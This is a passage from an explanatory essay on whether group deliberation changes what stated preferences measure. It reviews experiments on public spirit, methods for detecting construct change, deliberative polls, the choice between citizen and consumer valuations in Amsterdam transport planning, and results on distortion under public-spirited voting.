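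The generous members of mixed groups moved the other way. They had kept 3.16 points on their own, but voted to keep 3.86 in the group, then returned to 3.26. If discussion had led everyone to ask what was right for the refugees, generous people would probably not have decided to give less. Compromise explains both movements better. Groups were also keen to agree. Of the 37 that could have settled the matter by taking the middle vote, 29 were unanimous anyway.

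Because every group both talked and voted, the design cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having to decide jointly. Jachimowicz and Puppe conclude that the moderation did not persist once people decided alone, and this return to earlier choices suggests that the joint decision mattered a lot. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 6.52 points as the amount these selfish participants now wanted to keep. An agency could make the same mistake if it treated a group's agreed willingness to pay for a forest as what each member wanted to pay.

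### When groups are more selfish than individuals

In some experiments, groups have acted less public-spiritedly than individuals. In a dictator game, one side decides how to split a sum of money and the other side has to accept it. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter, in *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered*, had the same people play alone and in teams. The teams were more selfish, and the most selfish member had the strongest influence on the team's decision. An earlier experiment by Cason and Mui (1997) found that teams were more altruistic than individuals, but Luhan and colleagues note that most research on team decisions agrees with their result.

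Groups can also treat outsiders badly. Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed many experiments in 2003 and found that groups generally competed harder against each other than individuals did. In a column reprinted by Naked Capitalism (2019), researchers who compared individual adolescents with groups of three in Uganda and Slovakia argued that joining a group makes people nastier to outsiders.

These results do not contradict Elster's account of why discussion favours public reasons. In that account, a speaker has to give a reason that counts for the listeners. If the listeners belong to the speaker's own team, "we will all get more money" is such a reason. A meeting of sawmill owners near Ilomantsi would readily accept "our mills need the timber", but the argument would be less persuasive if hikers and forest wardens were present.

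Teams in a dictator game discuss how much to give to people who are not in the discussion. In the Lyon experiment, the rich members had to talk to the people whose payments they could reduce. A civic forum of randomly chosen residents is closer to the Lyon experiment, but it still leaves out future generations and people elsewhere who care about the forest.

But the presence of the people affected cannot be the whole explanation, since no refugees took part in the German chats and selfish people still gave more. Perhaps participants felt that a refugee organisation had a stronger claim to their money than another team of players would. The experiments differ in too many other ways for us to know.

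*Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews the economic research and finds that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices that standard game theory predicts. One plausible reason is that several people are better than one at working out how to get what they want. Discussion would then help people play selfishly when the task rewards it. It would also help a group with a shared goal to reach that goal, and observers might mistake the group's success for greater public spirit.

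### Better decisions without more effort

*Participation Improves Collective Decisions (When It Involves Deliberation)* (Grillos, 2021) reports an experiment with 570 people in Nairobi, Kenya. They were put in teams of five, and each team earned money for a shared fund by doing one of three tasks, such as counting letters on a screen, then divided the earnings equally. Some teams discussed which task to choose until they all agreed. Others voted without discussion, and a control group had its tasks chosen by random draw.

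Teams that discussed the choice earned 11 per cent more than the control group. This was because more than 65 per cent of them picked the task their members were best at, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the teams that voted and about 30 per cent of those whose task was drawn at random. Grillos had tested everybody on all three tasks beforehand, so she could check whether people also worked harder for the team than their ability predicted. She found no statistically significant increase in effort.

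Effort is a good measure of public spirit in this experiment because a participant who worked harder did all the extra work herself but received only a fifth of the money it earned. Discussion made the teams better at choosing a task but didn't clearly make their members more willing to work for one another. The experiment could have missed an increase smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

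Discussion also changed what people said they wanted. About 31 per cent of people in the discussion teams switched to preferring the task their team chose, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in the other conditions. But everybody gained when the team picked a profitable task, so a purely self-interested person could have switched too. People who switched seemed to work somewhat harder, but that result was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons Grillos made.

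Results from villages are hard to interpret for a different reason, as they have more than one plausible explanation. *Deliberation and Ethical Voting Behavior* reports an experiment in Benin where 60 villages held town-hall meetings during an election campaign and 90 had the usual campaign. The meetings raised turnout. People may have felt a stronger civic duty, since voting takes time and a single vote rarely changes a result, but political meetings can also make a candidate's supporters keener. ICLD (2026) reports a trial in Kenya where villagers chose health projects by different procedures. Average infant mortality fell by 29 per cent in the villages that used deliberation and by 27 per cent in those that voted. Structured participation also made people more willing to invest in community projects. Since villages that voted did almost as well, discussion may have added little to the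 benefits of having a say.

### What seems to cause the shift, and how large it is

Among people who had something to lose, the clearest public-spirited shift occurred in Lyon. Equal numbers of rich and poor people took part, they had to share the same money, and most of the arguments they made were about fairness. Rich members who only read about the others' choices and wrote an essay hardly changed their answers. For people like them, contact with those who would bear the cost seems to matter more than time to think.

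Random assignment probably helped as well. Members of the Lyon groups knew that luck alone had made some of them rich, so nobody could claim to deserve the larger payment. Ferreira and colleagues warn that real discussions also involve merit, responsibility and differences in status. The sawmill owner may have spent thirty years building the business, and could give reasons for keeping it open that a student assigned to the top position did not have.

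An organiser who wants to learn what people privately think after such a discussion should also avoid making them agree on an answer. In the German experiment, having to agree led generous people to keep more and selfish people to give more. Private ballots remove the need to compromise, but they can't remove participants' loyalty to people they have just met.

Where these conditions hold, the immediate shift can be fairly large. Rich members in Lyon moved by about 31 per cent of the full scale, and selfish people in Germany gave up another 19 to 23 per cent of their points. In New Haven, discussing revenue sharing moved opinions by about 16 per cent of the scale compared with discussing the airport, though learning may explain as much of that change as public spirit does. The scales measure different things, so these percentages give only a rough idea of the size of the shift. The Texas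 rise of 32 percentage points is not comparable, because it measures the increase in the share of people willing to pay anything at all.

The shift was much smaller once people left the group. Rich members in Lyon were only 8 per cent of the scale above where they had started, and the selfish participants in Germany gave only about 4 or 5 per cent more of their points than at first. These results come from the same session as the discussion, so they don't show how people would answer months later.

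Straight after the chat in Lyon, 40 per cent of rich members still preferred the more unequal division in every comparison. If a weekend near Ilomantsi had a similar effect, Sunday's average answer would mix the views of people who had come to care about their neighbours' interests with those of people still thinking only about their own.

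## How could one tell a new construct from a steadier measure of the old one?

Most studies of discussion report how far the average answer moved, which cannot show what the answer measures. The household's rise from 20 to 60 euros could come from learning more about the forest or from switching to "our fair share". An unchanged average is no more informative. In Nyborg's model, utilitarians who have similar tastes and incomes, and who expect everybody to pay, could all switch from answering as consumers to answering as citizens without changing the average.

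*Reliability*, the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error, looks like a better guide. Researchers estimate it from how closely repeated answers agree. Suppose people gave different sums when an interviewer asked them the same question twice before the weekend, but nearly the same sum both times after it. The later answers would be more reliable, but not necessarily a better measure of the preference people had all along.

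### A steadier answer about something else

Take an invented population in which P is what the forest is worth to a person privately and S is the person's judgment about what the community ought to do for it, on the same scale. P and S are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Before discussion, people mostly report P, with a lot of random error:

before = 0.8P + 0.2S + error (variance 1).

Afterwards they mostly report S, with less error:

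after = 0.2P + 0.8S + error (variance 0.25).

The error-free part of the answer has a variance of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 both times. Reliability therefore rises from 0.68 / 1.68 = 0.40 before discussion to 0.68 / 0.93 = 0.73 afterwards, so the answer has become steadier. But the two error-free parts have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so they correlate at only 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47. They would correlate at 1 if the later answer were just a cleaner copy of the earlier one, so the answer has also come to measure something different. If P and S have the same average, the average answer stays the same despite this change.

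Nobody observes error-free answers, but researchers can estimate how they correlate. They divide the correlation they observe by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which here gives

0.256 / √(0.405 × 0.731) = 0.47.

To do this, the organisers need to know how reliable the answers are at each stage, which they cannot learn from one answer before the discussion and one after. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, note that researchers repeat a question for two purposes, to calculate measurement error and to measure true change. A household that says 20 and then 60 could be showing either. So the organisers would have to ask at least twice before the discussion and at least twice after it. The gaps between repeats at each stage would have to be short enough for people's views to stay the same, but long enough for them to forget the exact sum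 they gave.

A corrected correlation well below 1 shows that less error does not fully explain the change in answers. It does not prove that the construct has changed, because information can alter private benefits by different amounts for different people. The hiker may learn that her favourite path floods every spring, while the teacher may learn that her school could hold classes in the forest. In the invented population, suppose people went on reporting 0.8P + 0.2S, but new information changed their private benefits so that these correlated with the old ones at only 0.44. The error-free answers would again correlate at 0.47. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to find out what people based their answers on.

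### Three ways for a score to change

Researchers evaluating company training programmes faced the same problem in the 1970s. Employees rated their workplace before and after a course, and a higher rating afterwards could mean several things. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) distinguished three, which they called alpha, beta and gamma change.

*Alpha change* is real change in what people are rating, with the scale and the concept unchanged. *Beta change* is a change in how people use the scale. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) gives the example of someone who rates a behaviour 2 at the first test and the identical behaviour 3 at the second. *Gamma change* is a change in the concept itself. For example, "peer leadership" may mean something quite different to employees after a course on it. Bedeian and colleagues think that comparing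 scores from before and after is then virtually meaningless, unless the course was meant to change the concept.

In the forest case, alpha change occurs if the household learns about the forest and now gets more out of it. Beta change is a bigger risk with ratings from 0 to 10 than with sums of money, since 60 euros buys the same groceries on Friday and on Sunday. It can still affect questions about cost, as it did in the Texas electricity polls if participants came to think of a smaller sum as "expensive". Gamma change occurs if "worth" stops meaning "what we get out of it" and starts meaning "what a household like ours ought to pay". The different-construct reading is that discussion causes gamma change, whereas the same-construct reading allows for alpha change, beta change and less error.

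One way to look for these changes is to ask the household on Sunday what the forest was worth to it on Friday. If it says 20, it regards the rise from 20 to 60 as a real change. If it says 60, it does not think the forest has become more valuable to it, so either Friday's answer was poor or the household now understands the question differently. The method depends on memory, and people who have spent a weekend on the discussion may want to believe it changed them.

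Another method examines whether a set of questions still hangs together in the same way, which statisticians call *measurement invariance*. Suppose the forest questionnaire contains several questions about the household's own visits and enjoyment, several about duties to neighbours and later generations, and the payment question. A *factor* is an unobserved variable that explains why answers to some questions go together, and a *loading* is the strength of the link between a question and a factor. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, set out the model as

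answers = loadings × factors + remainder.

The researcher first tests whether the answers vary and covary to the same extent before and after discussion. If they don't, the researcher locates the difference by testing whether the same factors appear both times, whether those factors vary and correlate as before, whether the loadings are equal, and whether the variance left unexplained by the factors is the same.

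In the invented population, the variance of the payment question's remainder falls from 1 to 0.25 under both readings, so only the loadings can distinguish them. The loadings stay at 0.8 for the private factor and 0.2 for the public one if the construct is the same, and they swap if it is new. Schmitt and colleagues treat a change in the factors as gamma change and a change in the loadings as beta change. By that rule, the swap would count only as people using the scale differently, even though the payment question has gone from being mostly about private benefit to being mostly about public duty. It is therefore more important to report which loadings changed than what type of change it is called.

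The methods can also disagree. Schmitt and colleagues tried three of them on 110 students who rated their teacher twice, first early in a course and then around the first exam. For the second rating, 61 students responded just before the exam and 49 just after. Two methods led to reasonably similar conclusions, but the third, which compared ratings of the actual course with ratings of an ideal one, gave rather different results. An exam may not be enough to change what students mean by good teaching, so this was not a demanding test of the methods. Still, Schmitt and colleagues concluded that researchers needed much more experience with the methods before they could say what beta or gamma change means in practice. Many payment surveys also include only one payment question and nothing that would show which factor it belongs to.

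### Which variables predict the answer

A simpler test looks at what predicts people's answers. The table shows how much of the variation in the invented answers comes from each source:

| Source of variation | Before discussion | Afterwards, if only error fell | Afterwards, if the construct changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | 38% | 69% | 4% |
| Public judgment | 2% | 4% | 69% |
| Random error | 60% | 27% | 27% |

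When measurement error falls and nothing else changes, the share of the variance that each predictor explains grows by the same factor (about 1.8 here). Finding that one variable predicts the later answers better is therefore not enough to show that the construct has changed. If it has, private predictors lose strength while public ones gain it.

Income and political views are poor predictors for this purpose because either can affect both what a forest is worth to a household and what the household thinks is fair. How far people live from the forest and how often they go there would be better predictors of what it is worth to them, and their views about what governments owe to people who will never visit would be better predictors of what they think is fair.

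Researchers should measure both kinds of predictor again after the discussion. Otherwise, a household that learned something about its own use of the forest would appear to have stopped caring about that use. P and S will also correlate in real populations, so the contrast between the last two columns will be smaller than in the table and harder to detect in a small sample.

### Which reasons people give

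Asking people what they considered is more direct. In the closest existing test, Dietz, Stern and Dan (2009), *How Deliberation Affects Stated Willingness to Pay*, asked some people what they would pay to mitigate carbon dioxide emissions after a structured group discussion, and asked others without one. In the groups, each person first wrote down the factors that mattered to them, and then everybody discussed the lists. Bunse, Rendon and Luque (2015), *What can deliberative approaches bring to the monetary valuation of ecosystem services?*, reviewed 29 papers on deliberative monetary valuation and placed the experiment among three that had between 72 and 108 participants in 8 to 16 groups.

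Discussion did not affect the mean or the median sum. But people who had talked considered more issues, and the mix changed, with some coming up more often and others less. People who only filled in the survey thought about what matters when a charity asks for money, while those in the groups thought about what matters in assessing a public policy, which according to Bunse and colleagues included its side effects, feasibility and efficiency.

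This is good evidence that people can be answering different questions even when their average answers are identical. It also counts against the idea that discussion only adds information to what people were already considering, because then few issues should have become less common. One could still argue that the construct stayed the same, because people wanted effective climate policy all along and the groups helped them drop considerations that had little to do with it.

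The experiment fits the different-construct reading less neatly than it first appears to. A gift to charity already benefits somebody else, so the survey respondents were not obviously reporting a private want. The change was from donor to policy analyst, and the respondents may never have answered as consumers. The groups also had to write down and share their considerations, which could make anyone sound like an analyst, and the considerations people list need not be the ones that determined the amount they stated. With about a hundred participants or fewer in the groups, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large difference in average willingness to pay.

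Other researchers interpret the sums people state in discussion groups differently. Bunse and colleagues report that Clive Spash regards them as charitable contributions, based on how worthy a cause seems. Dietz and colleagues found something similar among people who had *not* held a discussion. The designers of the Market Stall worried that participants would use the extra time to work out a "fair" donation instead of the most they would pay, and tried to prevent it. In a 2011 study, Szabó avoided having to infer what the sums meant by asking participants directly for a fair price that everybody should pay.

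People can agree on a payment and still have very different reasons for it. Lo (2013), in *Agreeing to pay under value disagreement*, studied small groups that discussed Australian climate policy. He used *Q methodology*, which groups people by how similarly they rank a set of statements. Preferences converged during the discussions, but all the sets of values he had identified were still present to a significant degree afterwards, and values and preferences did not change in parallel. Lo interprets this as a decline in consistency between people's values and their stated preferences, but he considers it acceptable in a society where people hold different values.

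That result fits neither reading well. If discussion gave a steadier measure of an old preference, the values behind that preference should predict the answer better afterwards. If discussion replaced private wants with public judgments, people's reasons should change along with their answers. Some of Lo's participants may instead have settled on a policy they found acceptable, much as people compromised over donations in the German experiment.

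### Whether private choices change

If the weekend made the forest more valuable to the household itself, its private behaviour should also change. It might visit more often or pay more for a cabin with a view of the old trees. If the household instead now reads the survey question as asking what the community ought to do, it can give a higher answer without changing its holidays, just as Sagoff kept buying disposable bottles while he lobbied against them.

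An experiment could check this with real money. A few weeks after the discussion, each participant would choose in private between cash and a non-transferable season pass to guided walks. They would also decide whether to donate to a conservation fund. More demand for the pass would suggest a higher private benefit. If only donations rose, people would have come to care more about others or about the forest's survival, which they could do as citizens or as Bergstrom's altruists. Unchanged demand for the pass would not rule out a private gain, because a household may enjoy knowing that the forest exists without wanting to walk in it.

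The Lyon experiment used real money and private rankings, but every choice was about how to divide a sum among five people. It shows how far generosity persisted outside the group, but not whether anyone's purely personal wants changed.

### What persistence can and cannot show

One possible test is whether answers given after discussion last. They should last if they better measure what people really want, and fade if they belong to a role that people take on for the event. The best long-term evidence comes from *America in One Room*, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questionnaires at home.

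Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined answers on 26 highly polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it was back up to 4.01. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. Health care was an exception, as the average fell from 4.03 to 3.79 and was still 3.81 the following July. Because the pandemic began between the weekend and the July survey, it is essential to compare participants with the control group, who did not attend. In that comparison, the overall long-term effect on policy views appears to disappear.

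Other effects lasted. In October 2020, a year after the weekend, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The participants had been slightly more liberal from the start, but Fishkin and colleagues found that their votes also differed from the predictions of a model fitted to the control group. Ten months after the weekend, participants were following the campaign more closely, knew more about who controlled Congress, and were more likely to think their political opinions worth listening to.

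Both readings can explain why people returned to their earlier policy views. If the construct stayed the same, people forgot the arguments and went back to less considered versions of the same opinions. Fishkin and colleagues take a similar view, holding that a poll of this kind captures what people think while an issue is fresh and that later fading does not undermine it. If the construct changed, people returned to their earlier views because they had left a setting that called for public judgments.

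If the new views had lasted, that would not have shown which reading was right either, because a well-informed preference and a judgment about what is fair can both last. Someone who has learned to answer as a citizen may keep doing so. The poll could not have distinguished the readings anyway, because its questions were about national policy from the start and nobody had to say what a proposal was worth to their own household.

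### Whether people change places

Averages also hide which people moved. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion. If they end at 4, 5 and 6, everyone has drifted towards the middle and kept their place in the order. If they end at 6, 5 and 4, the ratings are the same three numbers, but the strongest opponent has become the strongest supporter. A measure called *Kendall's τ* (tau) distinguishes these cases by looking at every pair of people:

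τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

It is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Beyond Polarization* to two large online deliberative polls held in collaboration with Meta, one about the metaverse in 2022 and one about generative AI in 2023. The metaverse poll had 6,342 participants from 32 countries and 6,101 controls, and the generative AI poll had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls. Assignment was random, and controls answered both surveys without briefing or discussion.

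In the metaverse poll, the median τ across 71 questions was 0.248 for people who took part in the discussions and 0.296 for controls. Across the 44 questions about generative AI, it was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls. Participants changed places more than controls did on 69 of the 71 questions and 41 of the 44. The difference is consistent but small. A τ of 0.296 means that about 35 in every 100 pairs of controls swapped order between the two surveys without any discussion, compared with about 38 among participants. Without a control group, nearly all of that reshuffling would have looked like an effect of discussion.

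In both real polls, agreement between the first and second answers fell, which is evidence against the simplest same-construct account, in which discussion only removes error. Less error in the second answer should make it agree *better* with the first. In the invented population, the two answers would correlate at 0.40 without discussion. The correlation would rise to 0.54 if discussion only reduced the error in the second answer, but fall to 0.26 if discussion also changed the construct.

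However, information that affects people differently would also reorder them, so a same-construct account that allows for such differences remains possible. τ could also fall without any change in the order of true opinions. If everyone's true opinion moves closer to the middle while random error stays the same, the error will reverse the order of more pairs. This is an unlikely explanation for the metaverse poll, where the spread of opinions usually shrank a little less among participants than among controls. It is harder to rule out for the later poll, where the spread usually shrank more among participants.

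Goyal and colleagues also examined transcripts from a third event, in which 617 people at American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. Average opinion moved towards a proposal when the statements in a group supported it, and more so when speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes. Whether a point was new made no detectable difference. New points should have mattered more if discussion worked mainly by filling gaps in people's knowledge, but the estimate for novelty is imprecise, and the briefing materials may already have supplied most of the facts. Participants in all three events answered questions about public policy, so reordering there is at most a sign that people reconsidered, and is little evidence about a switch from private wants to public judgments.

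### The missing experiment

The Finnish survey varied the wording but included no discussion, and Dietz and colleagues varied discussion but did not use separate consumer and citizen wordings. A study could separate the two readings by varying both independently. The organisers would randomly assign people near Ilomantsi to a consumer or a citizen question, and within each half to a group discussion or the same amount of time alone with the same material. Every version would describe the same kind of yearly tax, state that everybody pays it, and ask people to write down in confidence the highest sum they would accept. Some weeks earlier, a separate questionnaire would measure how people use the forest and what they think the community owes to others.

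With the numbers from the invented population, and setting aside new information for the moment, the two readings predict these correlations between people's answers and the two things that might lie behind them:

| Group | Same construct: private benefit, public judgment | Different construct: private benefit, public judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer question, no discussion | 0.62, 0.15 | 0.62, 0.15 |
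| Consumer question, discussion | 0.83, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.83 |
| Citizen question, no discussion | 0.15, 0.62 | 0.15, 0.62 |
| Citizen question, discussion | 0.21, 0.83 | 0.21, 0.83 |

The readings differ only in what they predict for people who discuss the forest and then say what it is worth to themselves. The other groups help interpret that group's result. The citizen groups show what a public judgment about this forest looks like, with and without discussion. The consumer group without discussion shows whether the wording worked. If its answers already resemble those of the citizens, as Miller and colleagues' follow-up question suggests happened in New Zealand, there is no private answer for discussion to displace, and the test fails.

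Comparing the average answers would be a rougher check. If discussion changes the construct, it should close most of a gap like the one in the Finnish survey by moving the consumer answers towards the citizen ones. If discussion only makes the measure of the old construct steadier, new information may move both averages, but there is no particular reason for them to meet.

Several weeks later, the organisers would ask everybody both questions, in random order. Both readings predict that people who did not discuss the forest will give roughly their old answer to the repeated question and a different kind of answer to the new one. Both also predict that people who discussed it and then answered as citizens will later give a public answer that matches their first. The predictions again differ for people who discussed the forest and then answered the consumer question. Suppose the household was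 in this group and said 60 euros on Sunday. If it later says that the forest is worth 60 euros to the household and that 80 would be a fair charge for everyone, Sunday's figure was a private valuation. If it says 20 for the household and 60 as a fair charge, Sunday's figure was a public judgment given in reply to a private question.

A household that answers 60 to both questions would not settle the matter, and one that has forgotten most of what it learned might not either. People who see the two questions side by side may also feel that they are supposed to give different answers. Because the order is random, researchers could check for this by comparing only the answers to the question each person saw first.

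Some households would probably switch and others would not. The later round would give a rough estimate of the share that switched by showing which of a household's two answers its Sunday figure resembles. It would not settle whether a citizen's judgment is a second ranking or one part of a caring consumer's single ranking.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Testing whether discussion affects consumer answers more than citizen answers takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. People who talk together also influence one another, so ten groups of ten provide much less information than a hundred separate individuals. The three studies that Bunse and colleagues list together each had only 8 to 16 groups. With so few, one persuasive forester could noticeably shift the result.

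## Which kind of answer should count in a public decision?

Suppose the household near Ilomantsi concludes that protecting the forest is worth 20 euros a year to the household itself, and that 60 euros a year would be a fair charge for everyone. The figure the agency should use depends on what it thinks a public decision is for.

Defenders of the 20 euros hold that people are the best judges of their own good. The household knows what its weekends in the forest are worth, but a citizen's answer also requires it to guess what the forest is worth to a hiker in the next village and how much the sawmill's workers would lose if it closed. If every household reports only its own gains and losses, each describes what it knows best and the agency can add them up. Cost-benefit analysis needs these inputs because it compares the winners' total gains with the losers' total losses, and citizens' answers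 would count some gains twice.

Consumer answers also protect unpopular pleasures. If most people in a town think dirt biking is vulgar, a survey that asks them to answer as citizens lets them treat the bikers' enjoyment as worthless, whereas one that asks people to answer as consumers counts it at whatever the bikers would pay. But what people would pay depends on how much money they have, so a rich biker's enjoyment counts for more than a poor one's.

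Defenders of the 60 euros point out that the decision will bind people who disagree with it. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) describes the ideal behind this view, that citizens owe one another reasons they can all reasonably accept for the policies they impose. A claim about what the region owes to later generations might give a sawmill worker a reason to accept losing a job, but the household's enjoyment of its walks does not. People's private spending may also be a poor guide to how they want the government to spend, a criticism reported in *Participatory Value Evaluation versus Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2019).

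A public decision needs both kinds of answer. People cannot judge whether closing the sawmill is fair without knowing how much the workers would lose, but adding up the gains and losses is not enough to determine whether it is fair to make those workers bear the loss.

### Different answers for different uses

A third view is that the agency should choose the kind of answer that suits its purpose. For cost-benefit analysis, it should use the average personal value, because multiplying that by the number of people gives the total benefit to compare with the total cost. For a vote, it should use the median citizen answer, because a majority will support any charge below that amount. Using the median also avoids having to add up opinions about other people's welfare.

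In the Finnish survey, the average consumer answer (41.7 euros a year) and the median citizen answer (68.1) were both well above the cost of about 10 euros per person, so protection would have passed both tests. The median consumer answer was below the cost, but it is the wrong figure for either test because it shows only that most people would lose slightly while a minority gained a lot.

At a cost of 50 euros, protection would fail the cost-benefit test but win the vote. Matching answers to uses prevents an agency from using a number for the wrong purpose, but it doesn't settle whether the decision should be made by analysis or by vote.

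### Sixteen transport projects and 100 million euros

This choice can redirect a lot of money. *Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2021) assessed 16 projects that Amsterdam's regional transport authority was considering. Together they would have cost 386.5 million euros, and the authority had 100 million to spend.

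The cost-benefit analysis multiplied each project's effects by standard Dutch values, such as 9 euros for an hour of travel time and 2.6 million euros for a life. Analysts generally infer such values from private choices. One project, a flyover on the A10 motorway, would save 70,000 travellers three minutes each on every working day. With 240 working days a year, that time is worth 7.56 million euros annually, or 149.4 million over 50 years with later benefits discounted at 4.5 per cent a year. After accounting for construction costs, noise and felled trees, the flyover's net benefit was about 107 million euros, the largest of the 16 projects.

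*Participatory value evaluation* instead puts people in the government's position. In an online experiment, 2,498 residents saw the projects' costs and effects and recommended a set that fitted the budget. They could also leave money for the following year or let an expert choose for them, and about 15 per cent let the expert choose. A statistical model used these choices to estimate how much people valued each listed effect, and how much they valued each project for other reasons. It then calculated the probability that each project would be better for society than saving the money, weighting every citizen's preferences equally.

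| Project | Type | Cost, million euros | Rank in cost-benefit analysis | Rank in participatory evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 flyover | Car | 40 | 1 | 13 |
| MacGillavrylaan extension | Car | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Faster road connection, Zaandam | Car | 50 | 3 | 15 |
| Extra lane, Bovenkerkerweg | Car | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Five more traffic police | Safety | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Stadhouderskade car tunnel | Safety | 40 | 6 | 1 |
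| Ilpendam pedestrian tunnel | Safety | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Traffic lessons for children | Safety | 50 | 8 | 3 |
| Cycle and foot bridge, Purmerend | Cycling | 4.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Hoofddorp–Aalsmeer cycle route | Cycling | 8 | 12 | 8 |

Both methods ranked a new bus line to IJburg last. But car projects fell far down the ranking, while safety projects took the top four places and cycling projects generally rose.

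For a budget of 100 million euros, cost-benefit analysis favours eight projects with a combined net benefit of 419.3 million. The participants' choices favour four: the car tunnel, the traffic lessons, the pedestrian tunnel and the Purmerend bridge. Only the last two appear in both sets, and together they cost 7.5 million. By the cost-benefit figures, the participants' set has a net benefit of 120.9 million, so someone who trusts that method would say that following the participants wastes almost 300 million euros.

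The standard values and the participants' choices differ most on travel time. Under the standard values, saving travellers a million minutes every working day is worth as much as preventing about 14 deaths a year. In the participants' choices, it was worth about a third of one death a year, though this estimate is very imprecise and leaves out any general liking for projects that speed up traffic, which the model counts separately. Participants were not simply careless with numbers, since they treated one death as equivalent to 8.3 severe injuries, close to the 8.7 implied by the standard values.

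Participants' written reasons suggest that some were answering as citizens. Of those who chose the extra police, 281 said that enforcing traffic law was worthwhile in itself, more than mentioned safety. More than half of the reasons for the Hoofddorp cycle route were about promoting cycling or getting people out of their cars. Urban planners cited by Mouter and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis misses such aims because people's past choices as consumers don't show what kind of city they want.

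Other reasons people gave would make as much sense coming from a consumer. Cyclists wanted the Stadhouderskade tunnel because they were tired of near misses, which the cost-benefit analysis did not count. In Ilpendam, people described pedestrians running through red lights to catch a bus, a danger the authority's policy makers had not known about in detail. A more thorough cost-benefit analysis could include both dangers, and might rank these projects higher even if nobody were asked to think as a citizen.

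The instructions also allowed participants to choose out of self-interest, and they disproportionately chose projects near their homes. In the Purmerend region, 28 per cent chose only local projects. In south-east Amsterdam, 8 per cent did so, and 37 per cent chose no local projects. The experiment therefore shows that the method of asking can change which projects win, but not how much of the change comes from the citizen role. The middle of the ranking is also uncertain, because most probabilities were close to 50 per cent, and even the top project reached only 56 per cent.

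### What public spirit does for a vote

A ballot shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, illustrate this with an example of 100 voters and two options, *a* and *b*. Fifty voters get a utility of 1 from *a* and 0 from *b*. The other fifty get 0 from *a* and 100 from *b*. The vote is tied, and if the tie-break favours *a*, total utility is 50 instead of the 5,000 that *b* would have provided.

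The *distortion* of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the winner's total utility under that rule. In this example the ratio is 100, but replacing the second group's 100 with a million would raise it to a million. If people vote only in their own interest, distortion has no upper limit under any rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance.

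Flanigan and colleagues then let voters care about everyone. Each voter values an option at

v = (1 − γ) × own utility + γ × average utility,

where γ (gamma) is the voter's public spirit, from 0 for someone who considers only themselves to 1 for someone who considers only the average. In the example, average utility is 0.5 under *a* and 50 under *b*. With γ = 0.02, a supporter of *a* values it at 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99, and values *b* at 0.02 × 50 = 1. So a weight of just 2 per cent on the common good is enough to make everybody vote for *b*.

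The general result follows from the same reasoning. Voters who care about the average and still prefer *a* must get a lot from *a* personally, or the larger average under *b* would have changed their minds. If at least half of the voters prefer *a*, their gains put a floor under *a*'s total utility, and

total utility of *b* / total utility of *a* ≤ 1 + 2(1 − γ) / γ,

where γ is now the public spirit of the least public-spirited voter. The limit is 19 when γ is 0.1 and 3 when γ is 0.5.

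With more than two options, the limit on distortion depends on the voting rule. Copeland's rule elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, and its distortion is at most the square of the limit above, however many options there are. When γ is 0.5, that square is 9. If the option with the most first places wins, the limit grows with the number of options and reaches 11 for ten options at the same γ. Electing the option with the fewest last places still has no limit. *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting* (Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to votes on which projects to fund from a limited budget, which is close to the choice in Amsterdam.

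These guarantees cover only the worst case, so more public spirit can still produce a worse result in a particular election. Suppose *a* is best for society, *b* second and *c* worst, and *a* is winning. If voters become more public-spirited, they may move *b* above *c* without changing where they rank *a*, and under any reasonable rule this will sometimes make *b* the winner. The model also assumes that public-spirited voters all judge the common good by average utility. Flanigan and colleagues leave open what happens if some care most about whoever is worst off.

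In this model, public spirit is a weight within a voter's single ranking. A voter with γ = 0.02 is much like Bergstrom's consumer who cares about others, and has no separate ranking as a citizen. The theorem is therefore a reason to welcome discussion if discussion makes voters more public-spirited, but not a reason to think that discussion changes what a stated preference measures. Flanigan and colleagues rely on other research for the effect of discussion, including the Texas electricity polls, where learning about costs could explain much of the change.

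The theorem supports using citizen answers for votes and consumer answers for cost-benefit analysis. Votes lose information about how much people stand to gain or lose, and public-spirited voters restore some of it. Personal valuations in a cost-benefit analysis already contain that information, but they express it in money, and the same sum matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

### Whether citizens should leave out their own interests

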